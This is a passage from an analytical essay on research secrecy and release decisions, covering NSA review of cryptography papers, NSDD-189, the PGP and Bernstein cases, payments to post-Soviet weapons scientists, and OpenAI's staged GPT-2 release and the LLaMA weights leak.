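In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He warned that uncontrolled publication could damage American intelligence and proposed a dialogue, but said the government might sometimes have to impose restrictions. He also denied that the agency had tampered with DES. Corrigan-Gibbs describes that denial as misleading, if not incorrect, in light of documents released later. A misleading statement about a public standard was a poor way to begin asking academics to trust judgements they could not check.

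### Voluntary review in practice

The American Council on Education, a university association, acted as the intermediary and set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF money. The group's nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. None of them had sought a clearance for the work, and they rejected compulsory review partly because they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

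In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency would promptly return it with any requested changes and explain them as far as possible. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to comply. In 1940, by contrast, Breit's committee could count on editors to hold a paper back.

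Davida cast the only dissenting vote. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real code systems, and that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review. Hellman, who had fought the NSA over DES, voted in favour after private talks with Inman.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It found security problems in two, which Wallerstein reports were resolved to the satisfaction of everyone involved. He doesn't list the authors, but MIT had already been sending its cryptography papers to the agency. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the reviewers may have seen a large share of them. But they could not know what they had missed, because authors who expected objections had a reason not to submit.

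The NSA worried most about a single "blockbuster" paper that would reach a journal before the agency's reviewers could object. The early record was too small to rule out such a paper. If one paper in 200 were that dangerous, a random batch of 46 would contain none about 79% of the time.

Johnson considers the review a modest success that required few changes. The NSA even helped Shamir get a secrecy order on one of his patent applications lifted. But a law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, concluded that the system had failed and that the country needed legislation. The review avoided further confrontations, but it could not stop an author who refused to take part. Inman recalled that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

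Conditions in the early 1980s were unusually favourable for such a review scheme. Wallerstein notes that the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and that the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. AI has a far larger workforce, so a similar scheme would need many more reviewers, and many authors would have no personal reason to trust them.

### NSDD-189: classify it or leave it free

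The disputes over cryptography were part of a wider argument about whether universities were giving technology to the Soviet Union. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a 1982 National Academy of Sciences review concluded that too much secrecy would discourage research and eventually weaken American security. President Reagan adopted a similar position in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

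The directive covers federally funded *fundamental research*, meaning basic and applied research in science and engineering that researchers normally publish. If officials think such work needs protection, they should classify it. Otherwise they should leave it unrestricted unless a statute requires something else, so Congress can still impose export controls or other limits. The directive doesn't govern research that companies pay for themselves, which includes most work on the leading AI models.

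NSDD-189 makes it harder for an agency to impose informal restrictions, such as asking to approve a paper it has not classified. This gives universities some certainty, but it means officials must either classify partly sensitive work, so that few students and foreign researchers could take part, or leave it open to everyone.

The Defense Department reaffirmed NSDD-189 in guidance cleared for release in August 2025, according to COGR, an association of research institutions. The department presumes that the basic research it funds, and the applied research it funds on university campuses, is fundamental. Since then the government has paid more attention to foreign access. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announced new protections against foreign influence and the theft of intellectual property. In August 2026 the White House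 called for new approaches to safeguarding research, as Graham (2026) reported in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*. It is unclear how far these policies will limit the openness that NSDD-189 was meant to preserve.

### PGP and the Bernstein case

By 1991 any interested programmer could read about public-key cryptography, but few people had software that made it easy to use. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, for encrypting email and files. He released it in June 1991 because he feared that Congress would soon require communications companies to give the government access to their customers' messages. Other people put it on the internet, and it quickly spread abroad.

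One person had thus made strong encryption available worldwide, although export rules still classed it as a munition. The unilateralist's curse applies to this case only in part. Zimmermann did not need anyone's approval, but he revealed no secret. He also disagreed with officials about whether private encryption was good at all, so more information about its effects might not have changed his mind.

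Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had illegally exported PGP. In 1995, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which the export rules treated more leniently than a disk. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The investigation may have frightened other programmers, but it did not remove PGP from foreign computers.

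Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules more directly. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the licensing system was a prior restraint on speech, the same objection *The Progressive* had raised in 1979.

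In *Bernstein v. United States*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. A federal appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. That autumn the court withdrew the decision so a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before they ruled. Like the *Progressive* case, *Bernstein* ended without a binding appellate ruling on whether officials can require permission to publish dangerous technical information.

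The government had been relaxing its rules throughout the litigation. In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls. New rules in January 2000 let companies export ordinary consumer products with keys of any length after a review, and let programmers publish source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuits were one cause of these changes, and another was that foreign suppliers were already selling encryption and software companies wanted to compete with them. The NSA also supported looser controls by the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

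### Short delays and a smaller harm than expected

The measures aimed at academics delayed publication by months at most.

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| Meyer's letter, 1977 | None, since the conference went ahead |
| Order on Davida's device, 1978 | About two months |
| Order on the Seattle scrambler, 1978 | About six months |
| Review clause in Adleman's grant, 1980 | Up to 60 days for potentially classifiable results |
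| Voluntary review, from 1981 | Usually none, because journals considered the papers at the same time |

Export controls slowed the use of strong encryption more than they slowed the publication of research. Through much of the 1990s, American companies could readily export mass-market software only if it used 40-bit keys. DES has 65,536 times as many possible keys. A company that wanted foreign customers had to weaken its product for everyone or make a separate, weaker version for export. Even so, Johnson reports that a March 1994 study counted 1,952 encryption products developed and distributed in 33 countries.

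The NSA mainly feared that foreign governments would learn to protect their messages better. Inman said decades later that these governments adopted the new methods more slowly than he had expected, so the damage was smaller. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he told Corrigan-Gibbs. Hellman added that people who use strong encryption often choose bad keys or make other mistakes that help an eavesdropper. But Inman left the NSA in 1981, and outsiders can't check how much intelligence the agency lost after that.

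Officials had also misjudged which research would matter. The NSA's 1981 history listed practical objections to public-key cryptography, including long keys and the danger of impostors, and concluded that it was not yet "a wave of the future". Public-key methods later protected most ordinary internet traffic. Inman eventually came to agree with much of Hellman's view. After thieves stole parts of the F-35 fighter's design, he said that if he faced the choice again, he would want companies to have strong encryption quickly.

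Hellman was less sure that he had made his decision well. He remembered telling himself during the dispute to forget about what was right, because he would never have a better chance to influence society. He still thought he would have done most of the same things, but a film about the Manhattan Project scientists made him worry that he had looked for reasons to do what he already wanted. Events largely vindicated him, but by his own account he may not have been the disinterested judge that Bostrom and colleagues' model assumes.

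## Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

In the American dispute over cryptography, most of the researchers officials tried to restrain had never worked for the government. The Soviet state, by contrast, employed nearly everyone who knew how to build its nuclear weapons, housed many of them in guarded cities and decided whether they could leave. When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, Russia inherited most of these people and kept many of the secrecy rules, but it sometimes went months without paying wages. Western governments feared that weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran or North Korea, so they began paying them to do civilian research in their own countries.

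### The closed cities

The Soviet Union built its closed nuclear cities in the 1940s and 1950s, far from other large towns. According to the introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), a study of the people who worked in these cities, outsiders needed a special pass to visit or move there, and residents needed official permission to leave. The cities did not appear on any map. Officials called each one by the name of a regional centre and a postal code, although the centre could be hundreds of kilometres away. The two laboratories that designed warheads were at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70.

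Residents of the closed cities had better food and higher pay than most Soviet citizens, and usually free housing, which helped the laboratories recruit top graduates. Losing a clearance ends an American designer's career, and a Soviet designer who lost his post presumably risked his home as well. The cities' isolation also made it hard for foreign recruiters to meet weapons scientists.

In November 1991 the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* published a classified Soviet list of ten closed cities with a combined population of 705,800, which proved authentic according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. By then the Soviet parliament had passed a law that made foreign travel easier, and Russia applied it from January 1993. Officials could still stop people who had seen state secrets from leaving for up to five years after their last contact with the secrets, and could extend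 the ban in individual cases. Russia could therefore lawfully stop a weapons designer from leaving, a power the Dutch authorities did not have over Khan.

### When the wages stopped

Soviet leaders had expanded science beyond what the economy could support, as the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) explains. State funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of a lecture by Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California.

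Conditions at the two Russian design laboratories were bad by 1993, according to *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union*, a 1994 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Managers had told scientists to grow vegetables to supplement their food. The staff went two months without pay in late spring and held protest rallies in June, after which payments resumed. A scientist with the highest Russian research degree earned less than a railway conductor.

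In March 1993 two Russian nuclear physicists told French television that they saw nothing wrong with helping Iraq or Libya get the bomb. Vladimir Belugin, the scientific director at Arzamas-16, said that spring that he had lost no workers despite offers from the Middle East. After the June rally he warned that it was risky to let such a laboratory suffer, and claimed that Iraq had offered $2 billion for a warhead. OTA found no independent confirmation of the offer and suspected that Belugin was trying to frighten the United States into sending more aid. Laboratory directors benefited from Western alarm, so their warnings are weak evidence of how many scientists were ready to leave.

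### A million people or a few thousand

Western officials had to decide which Soviet weapons scientists to worry about. On 15 January 1992, Robert Gates, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), gave the US Senate an estimate, which the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* cites. SIPRI reports a more detailed CIA estimate from about the same time and one by Robert Gallucci, then an assistant secretary of state. In November, the British minister Archie Hamilton gave Parliament his government's figures, recorded in Hansard (1992).

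| Source of estimate | Widest group | People with critical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | Nearly one million people involved in producing nuclear weapons | 1,000 to 2,000 able to design them |
| CIA, as reported by SIPRI | 900,000 civilians and soldiers cleared to work with nuclear weapons | 2,000 with detailed knowledge of design, and 3,000 to 5,000 with advanced knowledge of producing plutonium or enriched uranium |
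| Gallucci | Close to 100,000, including support staff | 100 to 200 able to direct a whole weapons programme, and some thousands who knew an important part of the work |
| Hamilton | 10,000 to 15,000 scientists with some knowledge of weapons production | 2,000 to 3,000 with access to the most sensitive information |

The totals differ so much because the officials counted different people. The 900,000 included soldiers who handled finished weapons, while Gallucci described the people who made them. The estimates of the core are much closer. If 2,000 of the 900,000 cleared people understood weapon design in detail, they made up about one in 450. Gallucci's smallest group matters most to a country starting from nothing, because a specialist in one component could help its programme but not run it.

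None of these officials explained how he reached his figures, and a foreign intelligence service could hardly have known what each Soviet engineer understood. Even if the figures were too low by a factor of three, the core would have been several thousand people at most.

### The International Science and Technology Center

In 1992 the United States and Germany led an effort to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. Weapons scientists would propose civilian research projects, and foreign governments would pay for the ones they approved. The European Community, the United States and Japan each contributed about $25 million at the start.

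The centre took so long to open that by July 1993 some Russian scientists had given up on it. The donors first had to agree on how to choose and control projects. Scientists at the laboratories then suspected that Moscow officials would keep most of the money, and nationalists in the Russian parliament thought that the West wanted to steal Russian expertise. The nationalists' suspicion was understandable, because a programme meant to keep weapons knowledge inside Russia also brought weapons scientists into regular contact with foreigners. President Yeltsin dissolved parliament in September 1993 and approved the centre by decree in December, and it began work early in 1994.

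American weapons laboratories had already begun paying their Russian counterparts directly. By the summer of 1993, Livermore had sent about $1 million to Chelyabinsk-70 for peaceful laser research, and Los Alamos had joint projects with Arzamas-16 worth about $500,000. OTA thought this worked better than the high-level diplomacy, but the money was limited because it came from the laboratories' discretionary budgets.

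The donors expected the Russian economy to recover within a reasonable time and offer these scientists other work. It did not recover fast enough, and the donors added more programmes. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) describes one begun in 1994 to involve weapons scientists in commercial projects and another announced in late 1998 to create jobs in the ten nuclear cities. The ISTC in Moscow and a similar centre in Kiev were still giving grants in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw from the ISTC, which moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan in 2015.

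### Did the grants make scientists less willing to leave?

Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tried to measure the effect of Western money by surveying 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes (*Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, 2005). Half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied. Ball and Gerber asked the scientists whether they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their fields. They also asked about changes in Russian science and about scientists' responsibility for how others use their research.

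About 21% said they would consider such a move, including 12% of those with Western grants and 25% of those without. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Scientists who had done weapons research were as willing as the others. Most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, and 61% said that Western money had encouraged Russian scientists to do more civilian work.

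The published percentages are slightly inconsistent. If half the sample had grants, rates of 12% and 25% would average about 18.5%, so at least one figure probably uses a different base or includes a statistical adjustment. But chance doesn't easily explain the gap between the groups. With about 300 people in each, the margin of error on a 13-point difference would be roughly six points, or somewhat more because colleagues at the same institute may think alike.

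The grants may not have caused the difference. Western reviewers may have chosen abler scientists, who had better prospects at home, and scientists who distrusted the West may have been less likely to apply. Ball and Gerber's conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, offers some evidence against the first explanation, because Russian grants, which abler scientists presumably also won more often, did not reduce willingness to leave. The second explanation remains possible, since scientists who welcomed Western partners may never have wanted to work in North Korea.

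The sample also left out the people who mattered most for nuclear weapons. The Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the nuclear complex, refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so they surveyed scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons. The 21% figure therefore should not be used to estimate how many of 2,000 warhead designers would consider leaving. The State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey to evaluate its own work, and Ball concluded that the funding should continue. This is a reason to repeat the survey independently, although the finding that a fifth of scientists might leave did not make the programme look good.

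Even for the people it covered, the survey measured only intentions, and no respondent had to decide whether to build a weapon. A respondent could say yes without having an employer, a visa or a family willing to move, and might have had an ordinary university job in mind. Others might have lied to avoid suspicion.

Tikhonov had earlier reached some of the people Ball and Gerber could not, surveying residents of five nuclear cities and workers at three missile enterprises. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001) said his results showed a high potential for a significant percentage to sell their services. He too measured willingness, after almost a decade of poor conditions.

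### Who is known to have left

In 1992, Russian authorities at a Moscow airport stopped more than 50 missile specialists from flying to North Korea. This was the only known attempt by a large group to leave. All of the specialists had the necessary visas, which led the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to suspect that the authorities had set a trap. The group came from Miass, one of the missile cities, which had fewer restrictions than the closed nuclear cities. By 2001, according to the introduction to Tikhonov's study, nobody had produced concrete evidence that other specialists had left for countries that worried Western governments.

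China may have been an important exception. OTA cited reports that China had recruited up to 3,000 Russian scientists, mainly missile experts, at salaries of around $24,000 a year. Some worked from Russia by email. The number came from Chinese media, and it is unclear how many of these scientists knew weapons secrets. China already had nuclear weapons, but OTA feared that China would improve its missiles with Russian help and pass the technology on to other countries.

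Far more scientists left weapons work but stayed in Russia than emigrated. Schweitzer (2000) writes in *Swords into Market Shares* that few had sold secrets, but tens of thousands had gone to Russian cities to work as traders and handymen. A designer who became a trader still knew how to design a warhead, and his old laboratory could no longer monitor him at work.

Counting emigrants also misses people who pass on knowledge without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) thought the main danger had shifted towards Russian institutions training foreign specialists. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg, citing national security. The National Research Council warned in its assessment that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage and that the ISTC could not stop determined espionage. A successful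 spy would probably not appear in any of the evidence from the 1990s, so the lack of known cases shows only that nuclear designers did not leave in large numbers.

### A group small enough to pay

Western grants were probably only one reason most weapons scientists stayed. Many felt a duty to their country, and the state could refuse to let them travel. Moving to North Korea would also have been unattractive to a scientist who had a family and spoke no Korean. These reasons help explain why donors did not have to match foreign salaries. OTA estimated in May 1994 that a scientist could live on $300 to $400 a month, about a fifth of what China was reportedly offering. A grant could make staying bearable for a scientist who already preferred to stay, but a living wage would not keep an AI researcher whom competitors were trying to hire.

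Paying 3,000 people $400 a month would have cost $14.4 million a year. The ISTC's first three contributions could have covered those salaries for about five years, leaving aside equipment and administration. Paying all 900,000 cleared people at the same rate would have cost more than $4 billion a year. The ISTC was also open to civilian scientists, but it could afford to include nearly all the critical weapons scientists because there were so few of them.

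The donors could also find these people, because most of the important nuclear designers had worked for one ministry at two laboratories. The laboratories' managers knew what each person had done, and American weapons scientists were soon working with some of the designers.

Even in this favourable case, grants could only reduce the risk. If each of 2,000 people had a one in 1,000 chance of selling secrets, the chance that at least one would sell would be 86%. If a grant halved each person's chance, roughly the difference Ball and Gerber found in willingness to move, that figure would fall to 63%. Paying scientists to stay was a better defence against a foreign government that needed to hire a whole design team than against one that needed a single informant.

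## GPT-2 and LLaMA: release decisions in an open field

Most Soviet warhead designers worked at two laboratories, so Western donors could find them. OpenAI had no similar way to find the people who could build a model like GPT-2, which continued whatever text a user gave it. It declined to release the full version in February 2019. Within about six months, more than five other groups had replicated the model, and two students then published their own version. In 2023, Meta tried to limit its LLaMA models to approved researchers, but someone posted them online about a week later.

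Both companies restricted access to the weights but published papers explaining their methods, so people without access still had much of the knowledge needed to train a similar model.

### What OpenAI withheld

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. It released a paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

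OpenAI accepted that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many organizations did so at first, to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

AI researchers usually shared their trained models, and many disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction from academics who worked on language. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI mainly wanted publicity.

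In May OpenAI adopted a *staged release*, publishing larger versions one at a time so that it could watch how people used each one. The table gives the sizes from its later announcements. OpenAI originally listed the two smallest versions at 117 million and 345 million parameters.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the largest version OpenAI had released | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
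| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI also considered what others could already do. By May it believed many groups could train a model like the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding it would have protected little. It gave selected partners early access to the larger versions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, four research organizations, including Cornell University, were studying the full model by August.

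### One student held back and two published

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had replicated GPT-2 and intended to release his version. After talking with others, he decided not to. In *Addendum*, a note on the quality of his model, he conceded that it was imperfect but thought someone could still use it as a shortcut to a better one and save a good deal of computing power. He added that the model's quality did not affect his main arguments, and that releasing it would undermine them.

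Leahy did roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. He could have acted alone, but he discussed the decision first and deferred to people who were more worried than he had been. His restraint delayed the release of a full-sized copy by only about two months, because he had no influence over the others who could build one.

In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a model the same size as the full GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, states that neither had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google provided the computing power.

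The Brown students argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being difficult, and that they had shown it was not. They thought one more copy would add little danger, since an "overwhelming number" of people could also replicate the model. They also thought defenders needed large models, which were then the best tool for recognizing machine-written text.

Joliot had made a similar argument in 1939, when he refused to delay publishing his fission results on the grounds that other laboratories were working on the same problem. Both he and the students confused other groups' ability to publish with an intention to do so. OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had publicly released a full-sized model. Grover's developers had withheld their largest versions, and the AI company Hugging Face had decided against releasing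 the large GPT-2. If the students had imagined a vote among the groups able to publish, they would probably have expected to lose it.

However, they may not have known how many groups were holding back. They had contacted GPT-2's developers several times about technical details and got no useful reply. OpenAI acknowledged that groups found such conversations difficult because they had to discuss proprietary systems and often did not know whom to approach. If seven groups could publish and each had a 16% chance of doing so, as in the earlier examples, the chance that at least one would publish was about 70%.

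The Brown release was clearly unilateral, but it is a doubtful case of the unilateralist's curse, which requires publication to do more harm than good. OpenAI had already released a model half the size and planned to release the full one within months. The students made a full-size model public less than three months sooner.

### The evidence on misuse

OpenAI released the full model in November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* said that OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2's possible use for spam and phishing, but no working code, instructions or actual cases. When its partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, the full model scored 6.91 and the half-sized one 6.72. OpenAI therefore concluded that releasing the full model after the half-sized one added little risk.

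However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered this rate too low to rely on the detector alone. If 1% of texts were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human-written texts, only about 16% of flagged texts would be machine-written.

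The lack of known misuse is weak evidence that the full model was safe. A successful spammer has no reason to announce which software he uses, and a full-sized model had been public for less than three months. OpenAI itself said it could not be aware of every threat. Still, the model was probably less useful to criminals than OpenAI had feared, since it often needed several attempts to produce a good passage.

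*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it trained GPT-2, comparing the release decision to a financial trade in which an investor has the right idea but mistimes the market. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a "GPT-2 class" model for about $20. He may mean the smallest version, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the Brown students' $50,000. Even so, a developer who withholds a particular model can expect this to offer less protection as computing gets cheaper and methods improve.

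### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023. Its largest version had 65 billion parameters, more than 40 times as many as GPT-2. Meta offered the weights to researchers in universities, governments, civil society and industry around the world, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta promised to decide on each application individually.

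About a week later, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a download link for the weights. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) gives the handle as "llamanon" and reports that the download included the smallest and largest models. Meta has not publicly named the person responsible. The leaker may have believed that everyone should have the models, wanted attention, or got the file from someone else. Without knowing the motive, we cannot say whether this was good-faith publication.

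The speed of the leak suggests that Grimes's estimates for staff inside government agencies do not apply to people who download a research file. If Meta had approved 1,000 applicants by then, the chance of a leak in a given week would have been about one in 13,000 at Grimes's lowest rate and about one in 240 at the rate he derived from the FBI case. Such a quick leak would have been very unlikely if either rate applied to LLaMA, although a single case, chosen because the secret got out, cannot give a reliable rate for other releases.

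Meta did not deny the leak. It asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a copy on copyright grounds, and the head of Hugging Face warned users against uploading the weights. These efforts could make the files harder to find, but they could not delete copies that people had already downloaded. Meta also said it would keep sharing LLaMA with approved researchers and that its approach balanced "responsibility and openness".

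In Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, a researcher named Biderman pointed out that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version of the leaked model. Users of 4chan nevertheless claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines, presumably in a smaller version.

In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how it had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA. A statement from Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), described Meta's vetting and safeguards as apparently minimal. In their letter, written as leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), the senators contrasted LLaMA, which could be downloaded, with other companies' models, which remained under central control. They were concerned about fraud, malware and harassment, according to VentureBeat's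 *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science at a staff meeting that week. Soon after, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans for a version that businesses could use, and Meta released Llama 2 in July. A weapons laboratory that lost a design would tighten its rules, but Meta could respond to its leak by releasing more because it was free to decide that the weights did not need to be secret.

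### A licence compared with a clearance

Meta's licence and the American security clearance system both require people to get approval before they receive restricted material, but officials deciding on a Q clearance look for debts, dishonesty and foreign pressure, and often take months. Meta was offering a research tool to strangers in many countries and had neither the legal powers nor a good reason to investigate them so thoroughly. It could infer from a university affiliation that an applicant probably did research, but could infer little about whether he would keep a file private.

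Meta gave approved researchers LLaMA's complete weights. A weapons laboratory can divide a design among teams, but a language model with half its weights missing is useless to most researchers. Meta could have kept the weights on its own computers and let outsiders send questions to the model, as other companies did. That would have protected the weights but made it harder for researchers to study how the model worked or to modify it.

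The government also has more power over a cleared employee after approving her than Meta had over a researcher. It can suspend her access, end her career and prosecute her. Meta could sue a researcher who leaked LLaMA or deny him future models, but he would still have his university post and his copy of the file. Because so many people had received the model, an anonymous leaker had little reason to expect Meta to identify him.

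OpenAI's arrangement with its GPT-2 partners was closer to the need-to-know rule. It gave the full model to a few named organizations, each with a specific research project, and no partner's copy is known to have leaked in the months before the full release. If one had, OpenAI would have had few suspects. The arrangement protected the file well, but it could not stop the Brown students from training their own version of the model.

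Meta's restrictions also held back researchers who obeyed them. Stanford University researchers adapted LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. They then withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed them with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, which pointed out that conscientious researchers would obey the licence and bad actors would use the leaked copy anyway. That was a good argument against keeping the restrictions after the leak, but a weaker one against imposing them in the first place, since bad actors had no copy until someone broke the rules.

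### What researchers think of review

A few weeks after the Brown release, while OpenAI was still withholding its own full model, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about their publication norms. They contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019 (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

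Of the respondents, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise prepublication review, but only 20% agreed strongly. The question described review as a norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing. Respondents could agree without accepting that a reviewer, let alone a government official, should be able to block a paper. They were therefore supporting something much milder than the classification review that weapons designers must accept for life.

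Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Among those asked, 84% said a general description of the methods "must be shared every time", but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Each respondent answered for three of seven items, so each percentage rests on roughly 225 people and has a margin of error of about five points, far too small to explain the gap. Most researchers would apparently have accepted OpenAI's decision to publish a paper and withhold the weights, but not a rule that kept algorithmic insight secret.

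The respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and the survey is now seven years old. Newer researchers may have joined companies where secrecy about methods is normal. But even if 59% still support review, that may not be enough to prevent unilateral publication, because nearly everyone who holds the research would have to cooperate. A voluntary rule would leave many people who might publish anyway, since four in ten don't actively support review.

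Researchers might resist military secrecy more strongly. Those working in the United States rated their trust in the American military at an average of 0.73 on a scale from zero to three, less than half the American public's 1.56. If their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly or online. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but a government that wanted to classify AI research would be asking a group that distrusts its armed forces to keep secrets.

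Conferences have tried a limited form of review. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to describe the possible effects of their work, and it rejected four papers that year on ethical grounds after advice from ethics reviewers. Their authors could still post them online. Breit's committee had more power over physicists in 1940 because few other journals would have published an important American result.

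### The case for openness

Researchers outside a company can find faults that its own staff miss or would rather not report. Meta said it shared LLaMA partly so that others could help evaluate the models and make them more robust. Sharing models also lets universities and small companies build on work they could not afford to do from scratch. The Stanford researchers, for example, built Alpaca from LLaMA weights that they could not easily have trained themselves.

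*Runaway LLaMA* accepts that people may use open models for scams and propaganda, but argues that earlier ones such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B had done far more good than harm "so far". That record is relevant to models of similar ability. It is less relevant to a later model that could help someone break into computer networks, because an attacker might need only one success to do serious damage.

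Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reported that some supporters of openness thought the LLaMA leak would help by pressing developers to establish safeguards. Critics replied that open access makes it easier for bad actors to manipulate a model. Both could be right, since defenders and attackers get the same file. When OpenAI released its GPT-2 detector to help researchers, it acknowledged that the release would also help people evade detection.

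Secrecy also leaves the company that profits from a model as the main judge of its dangers. The NSA's critics made a similar complaint about encryption in the 1970s, when the agency asked academics to trust warnings it would not explain. Giving vetted outsiders access to the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, partly addresses this complaint without making the model public. But the company still chooses the outsiders, and researchers who need its permission for their work may hesitate to criticize it.

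The strongest objection to open weights is that their release is permanent. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it runs on its own computers can restrict or withdraw the model, but once it has published the weights, users can keep their copies and retrain them to remove safeguards. A developer that is unsure about a model's abilities therefore has more reason to delay publishing the weights, even if most releases turn out to be harmless.

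### Who can release capable weights in 2026

In 2019, two students with borrowed computing power could match OpenAI's best language model within months. They would have much less chance today, when companies produce nearly all the notable models in Stanford HAI's count. Hundreds of thousands of people may understand the basic methods, but few organizations have the chips, data and engineers to produce weights that rival the best.

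That makes weights easier for a government to control than algorithmic insight. Officials can identify the companies that train large models, just as the AEC could identify the four companies working on centrifuges in the 1960s. But those four obeyed American law and depended on the AEC for information. Several leading AI developers are Chinese, including Alibaba, which has published weights for many of its Qwen models. If the US government stopped American companies from publishing weights, users could still download Chinese ones.

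The best open models still trail the best closed ones in 2026, so a closed company's secrecy keeps an ability from the public only until an open developer matches it. That delay can be valuable if others use it to repair software or prepare defences. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's full weights, and about six months passed before the public had a copy of similar size. OpenAI's partners used that time to study misuse. With LLaMA, outsiders had only a week between the model's announcement and the leak of its weights.

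Companies can release a model's weights and still keep their methods secret, the opposite of OpenAI's choice with GPT-2 in 2019. Users can run and modify such a model without learning how to build its successor. A competitor that wants to build one may need to hire the people who trained the original.

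## How AI companies guard secrets among staff who change jobs

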